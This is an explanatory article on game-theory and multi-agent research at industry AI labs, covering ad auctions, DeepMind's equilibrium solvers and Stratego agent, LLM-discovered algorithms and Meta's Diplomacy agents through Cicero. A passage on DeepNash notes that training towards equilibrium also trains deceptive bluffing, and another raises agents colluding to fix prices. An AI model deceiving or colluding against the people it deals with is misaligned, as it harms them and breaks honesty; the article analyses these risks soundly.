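# Game theory and multi-agent research teams inside industry AI labs

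## The teams and the ideas they work with

Game theory is the mathematical study of games, which are situations where each player's result depends on the choices of all the players. Chess, price wars and busy road junctions are all games in this sense. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing, and a payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the result. Mathematicians and economists built most of the theory at universities during the twentieth century. Since the early 2000s, technology companies have hired many people who know it.

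The companies first wanted game theorists to help with advertising auctions. AI laboratories then employed game theorists to build programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy. Some of the same people now work on the language models behind chatbots and on agents, AI programs that carry out tasks for someone.

### Advertising auctions

Search engines sell the space beside their results keyword by keyword. Overture, a company that Yahoo! later bought, introduced a new way of doing this in 1997. Each advertiser named a price per click, the highest bidder got the top slot, and everyone paid their own bid. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, used a small example to explain why this went wrong. (Edelman was at Harvard, Ostrovsky at Stanford and Schwarz at Yahoo! Research.)

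Suppose a page has two slots, which bring 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to outbid the third. The first bids $2.02 to take the top slot, the second responds with $2.03, and they keep outbidding each other until the price reaches about $3. At that point the top slot's extra clicks are no longer worth the extra cost to the second advertiser, who drops back to $2.01. The first then lowers its bid to $2.02, and the cycle repeats. Because no set of bids is stable, advertisers had a reason to buy software that rebid for them. An advertiser whose software rebid faster than its human rivals could hold the top slot for $2.02 a click, however much the click was worth.

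In February 2002, Google changed the payment rule so that each advertiser pays the next-highest bid plus about a cent. In the example, honest bids of $10, $4 and $2 now cost the top two advertisers about $4 and $2 a click. These bids form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no advertiser can gain by changing only their own bid. However, Edelman and colleagues proved that honest bidding is not always an equilibrium in this type of auction. Advertisers used it anyway, and it produced more than 98 percent of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005.

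Hal Varian, the Berkeley economist who became Google's chief economist, started there as a consultant in May 2002, three months after the new auction launched, according to the Kansas City Fed's short biography *Hal R. Varian* (2012). He explained the auction and helped tune it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Hal Varian on Taking the Academic Approach to Business (Ep. 69)* (2019), he said his model of the auction grew out of a theoretical paper he had published in 1982. The model starts from a list of inequalities stating that each advertiser prefers their own slot at its price to any other slot at that slot's price. Working through these inequalities gives a formula for what the prices should be. Edelman and colleagues reported that Varian had checked such equilibria against Google's data and found a reasonably accurate fit.

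Companies kept needing such people because advertisers adjust their bids to every change in the rules. An engineer therefore can't reliably predict a new rule's revenue by replaying last month's bids under it. Game theory offers a way to estimate what advertisers would bid instead. The effort is worthwhile because these companies run "billions and billions of auctions per month," as Susan Athey, a Stanford economist and long-term consultant to Microsoft, said in AdExchanger's *How academia is shaping ad tech and platform business models*.

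### The main groups

Google Research's market algorithms team is the most direct descendant of that work. According to its *Market algorithms* page, the team's mission is efficient marketplaces across Google, and its research serves "Ads and other market-based products". Its main tool is mechanism design, choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants. Google researchers have since applied the same methods to token auctions, in which advertisers bid to influence the text that a language model writes.

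Microsoft has two groups in this area. Microsoft Research's *Economics and Computation* describes the New England group as bringing economists and computer scientists together to design and build markets and platforms. The Algorithmic Economics group in New York works on auctions, crowdsourcing, prediction markets and online advertising, and Microsoft Research has listed Nicole Immorlica, Alex Slivkins and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan among the group's members.

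DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, came to game theory through its work on games. Its Game Theory & Multi-Agent team described itself in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022), a survey with 27 authors, all at DeepMind. The team computes equilibria, trains agents to negotiate and cooperate, designs mechanisms and works out how to rank players. Its methods include policy-space response oracles, a family of methods that train an agent by adding best replies to a growing pool of strategies.

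Meta's lab, FAIR (originally Facebook AI Research), is best known in this field for its work on poker and Diplomacy, including Cicero, an agent that negotiates with human Diplomacy players in English. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind that work, later moved to OpenAI and in 2024 began recruiting for a new multi-agent team there. The Decoder's *What comes after o1* quoted his reason: "We view multi-agent as a path to even better AI reasoning." Brown gave much the same account two years later in *Noam Brown*, a podcast interview with Patel (2026), saying that a single model takes too long if it has to think for months, so OpenAI has many agents think at once.

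DeepMind's theorists have also moved towards language models in their publications. The 2022 survey had one short subsection on language. By 2025 its first author, Ian Gemp, had published *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, according to ML Anthology's *Gemp, Ian*.

### When equilibrium is good advice

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game in which sensible choices lead to a bad result. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

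| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and both players get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both prefer 3 each to 1 each, but each would most like to be the only defector.

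Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. No fixed choice can be part of an equilibrium, because the opponent can exploit it, for example by playing paper against a player who always chooses rock. In equilibrium, both players pick at random, with a probability of one third for each option. Against rock, the average score of that mix is ⅓ × 0 for rock, plus ⅓ × 1 for paper, plus ⅓ × (−1) for scissors, which equals 0. The average is also 0 against paper and against scissors, so the mix breaks even on average against any opponent.

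The equilibrium mix is guaranteed to break even on average, but it does no better against bad players. If an opponent plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, always playing paper would win an average of ½ − ¼ = ¼ of a point per round, while the equilibrium mix would still average 0. But an opponent who noticed the constant paper could switch to scissors and win every round.

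The guarantee holds in every two-player zero-sum game. Let s and t be the two players' equilibrium strategies, and write u for the first player's payoff. Since t is the second player's best reply to s, switching to any other strategy t′ cannot help the second player. In a zero-sum game, this means the switch cannot hurt the first player, so u(s, t′) ≥ u(s, t). The first player can use s against a stranger, or even announce it in advance, and on average will never get less than the equilibrium payoff. If the game has several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one each player has in mind, because all of them give the same guarantee. This is why computing an equilibrium was a sensible target for two-player poker.

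The proof fails without the zero-sum condition. For example, two drivers reach a junction at the same moment. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both wait, both get 0, and if both go, they crash and get −10 each. This game has two equilibria, one for each choice of which driver goes while the other waits. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which they are the one to go, they crash, even though each is playing their part of an equilibrium. The failure is milder in the prisoner's dilemma. A defector never gets less than 1, so equilibrium play is safe in a narrow sense, but each player gets 2 points less than if both had cooperated.

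With three players, an equilibrium strategy can lose on average even when the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, nobody can gain by switching strategy alone, and everyone breaks even on average. But suppose two of them secretly use a shared coin to show the same side each round. The third player is then the odd one out half the time and loses 2 in those rounds, an average loss of 1 per round, whichever side they choose. The equilibrium strategy protects a player when one rival changes strategy, but not when two rivals work together. This matters in Diplomacy, a seven-player game that consists largely of alliances.

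At DeepMind, Gemp and colleagues made the same distinction. They called Nash equilibrium a widely accepted answer for two-player zero-sum games, but wrote that with more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, it is "less clear what optimal play entails". They gave this as a reason to train skills such as negotiation directly.

Two further ideas from the theory come up constantly in this research. One is correlated equilibrium, a rule for giving each player a recommendation such that no player gains by ignoring their own. A traffic light at the junction can do this by showing green to one driver, chosen at random, and red to the other. The driver with the green light does best to go, knowing that the other has a red one, and the driver with the red light does best to wait. Each driver then earns ½ on average. Without the light, the only equilibrium that treats the two drivers alike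 has each of them go with probability 1/11 and earn 0 on average.

The other idea is regret, which is how much more a player would have scored by playing the best single choice, picked in hindsight, in every round. Suppose the player from before who favours rock plays 100 rounds, with 50 rocks, 25 papers and 25 scissors, against an opponent who breaks even. Playing paper every round would have scored 50 − 25 = 25, so the opponent's regret is 25. Many learning algorithms push average regret per round towards zero. When both players in a two-player zero-sum game use one, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the pattern of play approaches only a looser form of correlated equilibrium, in which players must decide whether to follow the recommendations before they hear them.

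Regret is also useful for prediction. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019), which Google Research features among its papers, assumes only that an advertiser keeps regret low. It proves that an observer can then learn to choose nearly as well as the advertiser by watching the advertiser's choices, without seeing what those choices earned.

### Safety and capabilities

In AI research, capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not they make it safer. Safety work is meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and a safety agenda is a research programme with that stated aim. The same result can count as both capabilities and safety work. A method that teaches agents to reach agreements might stop them from ruining a shared resource, but it would also make them better at selling things, and perhaps at fixing prices with one another.

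Three tests help to place a given piece of research:

1. Was safety a stated aim?
2. Did a safety team, or a safeguard in a deployed product, use the result?
3. Is there evidence that the work reduced a risk by more than it raised capability?

The work on advertising auctions fails the first test, and nobody claimed otherwise. Judging by Brown's announcement, OpenAI's multi-agent team also started with a capabilities aim. DeepMind is harder to classify. In 2022 its team said its signature aim was to use DeepMind's resources to study and better understand multi-agent systems, though it also hoped to help with problems of cooperation between AI agents and people. Google DeepMind's October 2025 job notice, *Research engineer, game theory & multi-agent systems*, gave the goal as "safe, beneficial, and scalable multi-agent AI". The duties it listed were about fast code, large simulations and new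 learning algorithms. Google's *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026) lists nearly the same duties without stating that goal. It has only the company's general statement about safety and ethics, though it may be for a different team. In the same month, the company and several partners announced a funding call of up to $10 million solely for safety research, in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

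It is easy to state an aim, so it helps to ask who used the result. If a company runs a monitor on its own agents that its engineers built on the research, that would show the research was used, but citations from other academics are not enough to show this.

Comparing risk with capability is the hardest of the three comparisons, because the two have no common unit. Good evidence would measure some harm with and without the new method, such as how often a negotiating agent deceives its partners, and how much better the agent had become at getting its way. It would also account for what rival laboratories were about to publish. If a capability would have arrived within months anyway, releasing it did little extra damage, and a safety benefit that would have arrived just as soon should count for less for the same reason.

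## Equilibrium computation at DeepMind

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. Finding one for rock-paper-scissors takes a few lines of algebra, but poker and the board game Stratego are far larger, and each player hides cards or pieces from the other. DeepMind's game theorists therefore work with algorithms that approach an equilibrium through repeated play.

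### Counterfactual regret minimization

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced the standard algorithm for such games, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in the 2007 paper *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Marc Lanctot, who co-authored every DeepMind paper described below, wrote his doctoral thesis on regret minimization at the same university.

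A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, so many positions look identical. Game theorists call such a group of positions an information set, and a strategy must use the same mix of actions at every position in the set. Measuring regret over complete strategies is impractical in all but very small games. With only 20 information sets and three actions at each, a player has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, fixed plans to compare.

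CFR keeps a separate regret for each action at each information set. Every round has four steps:

1. Work out what each action would have earned at the information set, and subtract what the current mix earned there.
2. Multiply the difference by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to that information set. This leaves out the player's own choices, as if the player had been trying to get there (hence "counterfactual").
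3. Add the result to a running total for the action.
4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative.

Suppose the totals at one information set are −4 for folding, 6 for calling and 2 for raising. In the next round the player never folds there, calls three quarters of the time and raises one quarter of the time.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive local regrets, so reducing each local regret is enough to keep overall regret low. Once both players' average regret is below a small number ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from the average of its past strategies, though the strategy from any single round may still be poor.

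"Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information" (2007) reports a test of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) on two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has nearly 10¹⁸ positions. Treating similar hands as identical reduced the game to about 1.65 trillion positions. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds. An opponent in the full game might win more, because it can distinguish the hands that the simplified game treats as identical.

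### Policy-space response oracles

CFR stores numbers for every action at every information set, which rules it out for the largest games. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), all at DeepMind, proposed storing a pool of trained players instead, in *A Unified Gam­e-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats a loop:

1. Play the policies in the pool against one another and record the average results in a payoff matrix. (A policy is a strategy, here usually a neural network.)
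2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which a player's only decision is which policy to pick from the pool.
3. Train a new policy to beat opponents drawn from that equilibrium, and add it to the pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose each player's pool starts with only rock. The best reply is paper, which is added to the pool. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next reply is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No reply can beat that, so the loop stops. A learner that trained only against its latest opponent would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

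The pool in this example ended up holding every strategy in the game, which would be useless in poker. PSRO depends on a small pool being enough in larger games, which often seems to be true but isn't guaranteed in general. Its loop comes from an older algorithm, double oracle, which computes exact best replies. DeepMind's version trains approximate best replies by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and can weight the pool by rules other than equilibrium.

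Lanctot and colleagues also measured how agents trained without a pool perform with unfamiliar partners. They trained pairs of agents on a simple laser-tag game, then matched agents from separate training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Average reward fell by 34 percent on the smallest map and 72 percent on the largest. A parallel variant of PSRO cut those losses to 5.5 and 15 percent. Agents trained without a pool lost almost no reward in an apple-collecting game that required little coordination. The laser-tag result matters for safety testing because agents that do well with their training partners may do badly with new ones.

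To judge how close a set of strategies is to equilibrium, researchers use a measure called NashConv. For each player, take the most they could earn by switching strategy while everyone else stays put, and subtract what they earn now. NashConv is the sum of these gains:

NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [maxₛ uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)]

Here σ is the full set of strategies, σ₋ᵢ is everyone's except player i's, and s is any strategy that player i could use instead. If two people both play rock half the time and split the rest evenly between paper and scissors, each could gain ¼ by always playing paper, so NashConv, the sum of these gains, is ½. At a Nash equilibrium it is 0. Some papers divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability.

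A low NashConv means that strategies are stable, not that they are good for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection scores 0, while mutual cooperation scores 4 because each player could gain 2 by defecting.

### Why learning goes in circles

Training a new policy at every iteration is slow. A single network could instead play itself and shift towards whatever has been working, which is simpler but can fail even in tiny games.

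In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match, and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium both show heads half the time. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. Under a standard learning rule called replicator dynamics, an action becomes more likely at a rate that depends on how much better it does than the player's average. The rates of change are:

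x′ = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

y′ = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

When the second player favours heads, the first moves towards heads. The second then moves towards tails, the first follows, and the second moves back towards heads. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant as they move. It has its maximum value, 1/16, only at the equilibrium, so players who start anywhere else can never get there.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues, all but one of whom worked at DeepMind, proved a more general version in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020). It covers a broad family of learning rules in two-player zero-sum games with many moves and hidden information. If the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the players' strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started. Their average over time does approach equilibrium, as in CFR, but averaging neural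 networks is awkward because researchers must either store all the old networks or train another to imitate the average, which introduces errors.

The DeepMind group's remedy was to change the payoffs. Suppose a player with strategy π takes action a while an opponent with strategy ρ takes action b. The player's payoff r becomes:

r − η log(π(a)/μ(a)) + η log(ρ(b)/ν(b))

Here μ and ν are fixed reference strategies for the two players, and η sets the strength of the change. On average, the first logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the player's strategy from its reference, so the player is penalized for moving away from it. The last term gives the player a bonus equal to the opponent's penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum.

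Gemp and colleagues named the method after friction, which brings a swinging pendulum to rest. In matching pennies, the distance to the altered game's equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt), where t is time. A larger η speeds up convergence but moves the altered game's equilibrium further from the original game's.

Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) gets round this by moving the reference. It adds the penalty, lets learning settle, makes the settled strategies the new reference, and repeats. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) illustrated this on matching pennies in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They set η to 0.2 and began with a poor reference, in which both players show heads 99.9 percent of the time. Learning settled with the first player showing heads 89.6 percent of the time and the second 26.3 percent. Solving the same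 equations with those strategies as the reference gives about 47 and 39 percent, and one more round gives about 48 and 50. The 2020 proof of convergence assumes idealised learning and an equilibrium that uses every action, so it does not cover a neural network learning from sampled games.

### DeepNash and the agent that overtook it

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Each piece hides its rank until it fights. The game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. Perolat and colleagues report that CFR with compressed tables had handled games with up to 10¹⁴ information sets, far too few for Stratego.

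DeepMind's Stratego agent, DeepNash, combined R-NaD with a deep neural network and learned entirely from self-play. It didn't search ahead during play, though the team added filters to remove very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. It won at least 97 percent of its games against eight existing Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon website and won 42, which put it third in both the site's yearly and all-time rankings.

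DeepNash also learned to bluff without being programmed to. In one match it chased a strong enemy piece with a lowly scout, as if the scout were its top piece. The opponent sent a spy, the one piece that can take the top piece by attacking it, and lost the spy to the scout. When information is hidden, misleading an opponent can be part of equilibrium play, so training towards equilibrium also trains deception. That is harmless in Stratego, but nothing in R-NaD would discourage deception in a setting where it did harm.

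The evidence that DeepNash was close to equilibrium is indirect. Computing a best reply to its strategy is intractable in a game as large as Stratego, so the team judged DeepNash by its match results. It played various opponents over two weeks, so no single expert had long to look for a weakness.

A team from Carnegie Mellon, New York University, Stanford and MIT later ran a harder test. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called Ataraxos, which played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer could study its play between games and knew that it would not adapt to his. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

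Ataraxos also uses a KL penalty. It keeps the reference fixed and shrinks both the penalty and the learning steps during training. Sokota and colleagues took this idea from a 2023 paper co-written by Lanctot and Noam Brown. They added a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, so the agent can sample likely arrangements and play out each candidate move before choosing. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the main run used roughly 1/500th as much compute as DeepNash's.

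Such results now take little computing power in other games too. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for another hidden-information game in seven days on four graphics processors. It used ordinary self-play, with few of the techniques described above, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This kind of capability no longer requires a large company's budget, so one laboratory's decision to stop publishing would probably do little to hold it back.

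### An equilibrium for seven players

With more than two players, even writing down the game becomes difficult. A game with n players and m actions each has n × mⁿ payoffs. For 7 players and 21 actions, that is 7 × 21⁷, or about 12.6 billion.

Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021), all at DeepMind except one at the University of Liverpool, tackled a game of this size in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*. Their algorithm is ADIDAS, short for average deviation incentive descent with adaptive sampling. The deviation incentive is the same as NashConv, except that the algorithm adds a bonus to the payoffs.

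That bonus rewards randomness, and a number called the temperature sets its size. When the temperature is extremely high, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose uniformly at random, so ADIDAS starts there. It then adjusts the strategies to reduce the deviation incentive. Each time its estimate of the incentive falls below a threshold, it halves the temperature and continues from the current strategies. In almost all games, a single path of equilibria leads from the uniform starting point to one particular Nash equilibrium. Following that path avoids the problem of the two drivers at a junction, who may each have a different equilibrium in mind.

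ADIDAS samples the players' actions and looks up only the payoffs it needs, rather than building the whole payoff table, but sampling creates a bias. Suppose a player can take a safe action worth 0 or either of two gambles. Each gamble pays 1 against a different one of the opponent's two actions and −2 against the other. If the opponent mixes evenly, both gambles lose ½ on average and the safe action is best. But after seeing a single sampled action, one of the gambles always looks best. The randomness bonus and averaging over earlier samples reduce this error but don't remove it, so Gemp and colleagues could not prove that ADIDAS always converges.

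Their largest test used 21 Diplomacy programs, saved at different stages of one training run. Each of the seven players chose which program would play for them, and the payoffs were win rates. Estimating every payoff accurately would have taken more than 100 million games, even after removing duplicates. ADIDAS brought its estimate of the deviation incentive below 0.03 in under 100 steps, using less than 2.5 percent of that many games. The equilibrium favoured programs from later in training, as one would hope.

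A group of players might still gain by switching programs together, so the result is more useful for comparing programs than for advising a Diplomacy player. DeepMind researchers have since used similar equilibria to rate language models.

### Where safety stood in 2022

Equilibria were one of several lines of research in the team's 2022 overview. Gemp and colleagues also described agents that learn to cook alongside unfamiliar partners, auctions whose rules are learned by a neural network, and models of traffic with infinitely many drivers. They had recast a standard technique for summarising data as a game between its components. They hoped to use football data to build an automated video assistant for coaches, which would track players in broadcast footage and suggest tactics.

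Gemp and colleagues came closest to discussing safety in a short section headed "MA for Good" (MA stands for multi-agent). It partly covered cooperative AI, which studies how AI agents and people can understand one another, communicate, make credible promises and keep to shared rules. The researchers hoped this work would help with problems from traffic to pandemic preparedness, and pointed to the Cooperative AI Foundation, an independent body set up to advance the field. The section also covered simulations of how discrimination arises when agents judge strangers by their group.

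These are socially useful aims, and better cooperation might prevent some harm from AI systems. But the section included no measurement of a risk the team had reduced. In the papers on equilibria, Lanctot and colleagues instead presented PSRO as a step towards general intelligence, and Perolat and colleagues hoped that DeepNash would open up real-world problems that existing AI methods could not solve. On that evidence, the equilibrium work was capabilities research, though other DeepMind researchers later applied the same kind of solver to dialogue.

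### Language models that design the algorithms

By 2026 DeepMind was using language models to improve the solvers themselves. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, which starts from a known algorithm and repeatedly prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to modify the code. AlphaEvolve runs each new version on four small games, scores it by exploitability, and favours the better versions when choosing what to modify next.

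The search produced a CFR variant called VAD-CFR, which had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 test games against established versions of CFR. It was also cluttered. Li and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and found that three did most of the work:

- It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy.
- It forgets negative regret quickly, keeping only a third to a half of it each round, so an action that did badly early on can soon return.
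- It gives the latest regrets extra weight, as a guess at what comes next.

They kept these parts in a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR. Its exploitability was typically about six times the original's on the four games used in the search, but about a quarter lower than the original's on other games. Much of what the language model had added suited only the games used in the search. The 500-round delay may similarly suit only runs of a certain length, since every run stopped at 1,000 rounds.

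The same process produced a new way to weight the pool of policies in PSRO, which the researchers again simplified. Their version, PM-PSRO, compares each policy's payoff with the pool's average and quickly drops policies that fall below it. It had the lowest exploitability in 12 of the 18 games.

These advances are modest so far. Li and colleagues reported a single run of the search for each method, had no proof that the new algorithms converge, and tested only games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. People also had to decide which parts to keep. Still, language models now do some of the design work that used to depend on a specialist's intuition. Other researchers have taken up the approach, for example in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026).

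Li and colleagues ran all their experiments in OpenSpiel, a free library of games and algorithms that DeepMind released in 2019 and that also includes the code for ADIDAS. Lanctot's OpenSpiel 2.0, released in 2026, can output game states as structured text that language models read easily. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) introduced PlyBench, a test built on OpenSpiel that describes positions to language models in ordinary English. It checks whether each move was optimal, and disguises familiar games to test whether a model is reasoning or relying on memory.

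## Meta's Diplomacy agents and Cicero

While DeepMind's theorists worked on Stratego, Meta researchers worked on Diplomacy, a board game that players win by forming alliances and often breaking them. An equilibrium strategy gives no guarantee against such alliances. Noam Brown started on the project in 2019 and thought it would take a decade, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*. Three years later, Meta announced Cicero, which outscores most human players.

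### The rules of Diplomacy

Each of the seven players runs a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre, and a player who holds 18 of these wins. Everyone starts with three or four units and can build more by capturing supply centres.

On every turn, a player gives each unit one order. The unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water, or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support from a second unit to push out a defender, and the attack can still fail if the defender has support too. Support can come from another player's unit, and much of the negotiation is about getting it.

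Before giving orders, the players hold private conversations in pairs. Everyone then reveals their orders at the same time. Promises aren't binding, so a player who relies on a neighbour's support learns whether it came only when it is too late to change their own orders. In a variant called no-press Diplomacy, players can't talk and can signal only through their moves.

Many games end in a draw or at a time limit. Meta's researchers usually scored these by squaring each player's number of supply centres and dividing by the sum of everyone's squares. If the final counts are 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the squares add up to 238, and the leader scores 100/238, or 42 percent. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3 percent, which is the baseline for the scores below.

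A unit in Diplomacy has 26 legal orders on average and a player can have up to 17 units, so a single turn often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. Meta's agents use a neural network to propose a short list of plausible orders for each player, then search for an equilibrium among them.

### Why self-play was not enough

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned entirely by playing against itself, without human data. All four authors worked at Meta's lab. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78 percent over 26 games with top human players, after a correction for luck. That version is zero-sum, so the goal of self-play was a strategy that no opponent could exploit. DORA didn't fully reach that goal, since a program trained specifically to exploit it won at least 86 percent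 of the time.

The result was very different with seven players. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, scored 11 percent, which is below average. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored only 1.1 percent, so DORA was not simply weak.

For example, two allies might each have one unit next to an enemy province. They take the province if one attacks and the other supports, whichever ally does which. If both attack or both support, they get nothing. Either arrangement is an equilibrium, so a population can settle on one and do well with it indefinitely, while a newcomer who learned the other fails every time. Extra computing power doesn't help, because nothing in the rules favours the arrangement that people use.

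DORA did poorly even against agents trained the same way. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained it a second time from a different random start, one agent from either run scored only 3 to 8 percent against six from the other. DeepMind had seen the same problem in its laser-tag experiments. A version of DORA that started from a network trained on human games, and kept using that network to suggest moves, did far better, scoring 36 percent against six SearchBots.

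### Staying close to human play

A network that only imitates people fits in with them but tends to play worse than they do, especially where they plan ahead. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) at Meta, MIT and Carnegie Mellon combined imitation with planning in an algorithm called piKL. A player using piKL tries to earn a high payoff but incurs a KL penalty for moving away from a model of human play.

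Suppose for the moment that the other players' strategies are fixed. Let Q(a) be the expected payoff of action a, τ(a) the probability that the human model gives it, and π(a) the probability that the player gives it. The player chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the best choice of π, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so every action must have the same marginal value:

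Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ = constant

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The player starts from the human probabilities and tilts them towards actions that pay more.

Suppose a player expects a score of 0.30 from supporting a neighbour and 0.35 from attacking. The human model predicts that people in this position support 80 percent of the time and attack 20 percent. The odds of attacking are then (0.2/0.8) × e^(0.05/λ).

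- With a high penalty, λ = 0.1, the odds are 0.25 × 1.65 = 0.41, so the player attacks 29 percent of the time.
- With a low penalty, λ = 0.01, the odds are 0.25 × 148 = 37, so the player attacks 97 percent of the time.

Q depends on the other players' strategies, which aren't fixed in a real game. So piKL repeatedly applies the formula for each player against what the others have been doing, and outputs each player's average strategy. Jacob and colleagues proved that average regret, with the penalty included, falls towards zero. They also proved a limit on how far a player's average strategy can end up from the human model, and this limit shrinks as λ grows.

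piKL keeps its reference strategy fixed because Meta wanted the agent's play to stay close to human habits, whereas DeepMind's R-NaD repeatedly updates its reference strategy.

In no-press Diplomacy, piKL at λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent more than search with no penalty and still predicted human orders better. A small bias toward human play made the agent stronger, which makes sense in a game where it needs other players to cooperate with it. Jacob later applied a related idea to choosing among a language model's possible answers.

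### Diplodocus

Using a single penalty models all opponents the same way, although some people play by habit and others calculate carefully. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single penalty with a range. Seven of its eight authors were at Meta and the other was at MIT. Their agent, Diplodocus, predicts the other players' moves as if each had drawn a penalty at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It then chooses its own move with a penalty of 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to pick whichever move it expects to work best. On the first turn it uses larger penalties to make its openings more varied and more humanlike.

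Diplodocus also learned from self-play, but training penalized it throughout for departing from human play. It therefore learned how much a position is worth when everyone goes on to play like a strong human, whereas DORA's estimates assumed that the other players were copies of itself.

Meta tested four agents in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which power it controlled.

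| Agent | Average score | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, version trained with higher penalties | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, version trained with lower penalties | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot, trained to beat an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA, trained by pure self-play | 13% | 32 |

The tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus beats the best humans, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged, because the standard errors were three or four percentage points. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is too large for either problem to explain. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and each also picked a version of it as the one they would most like to work with.

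Diplodocus still played in ways people usually don't, despite the penalty for departing from human play. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, saw it play Germany mainly with fleets, while people traditionally use armies. Zijlstra hesitated at first but later adopted some of its ideas.

### How Cicero turns a plan into a message

Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversation between players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built it at Meta, and several of them were also affiliated with universities. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes a planning module that picks moves, a language model that writes messages to suit those moves, and filters that throw out bad messages.

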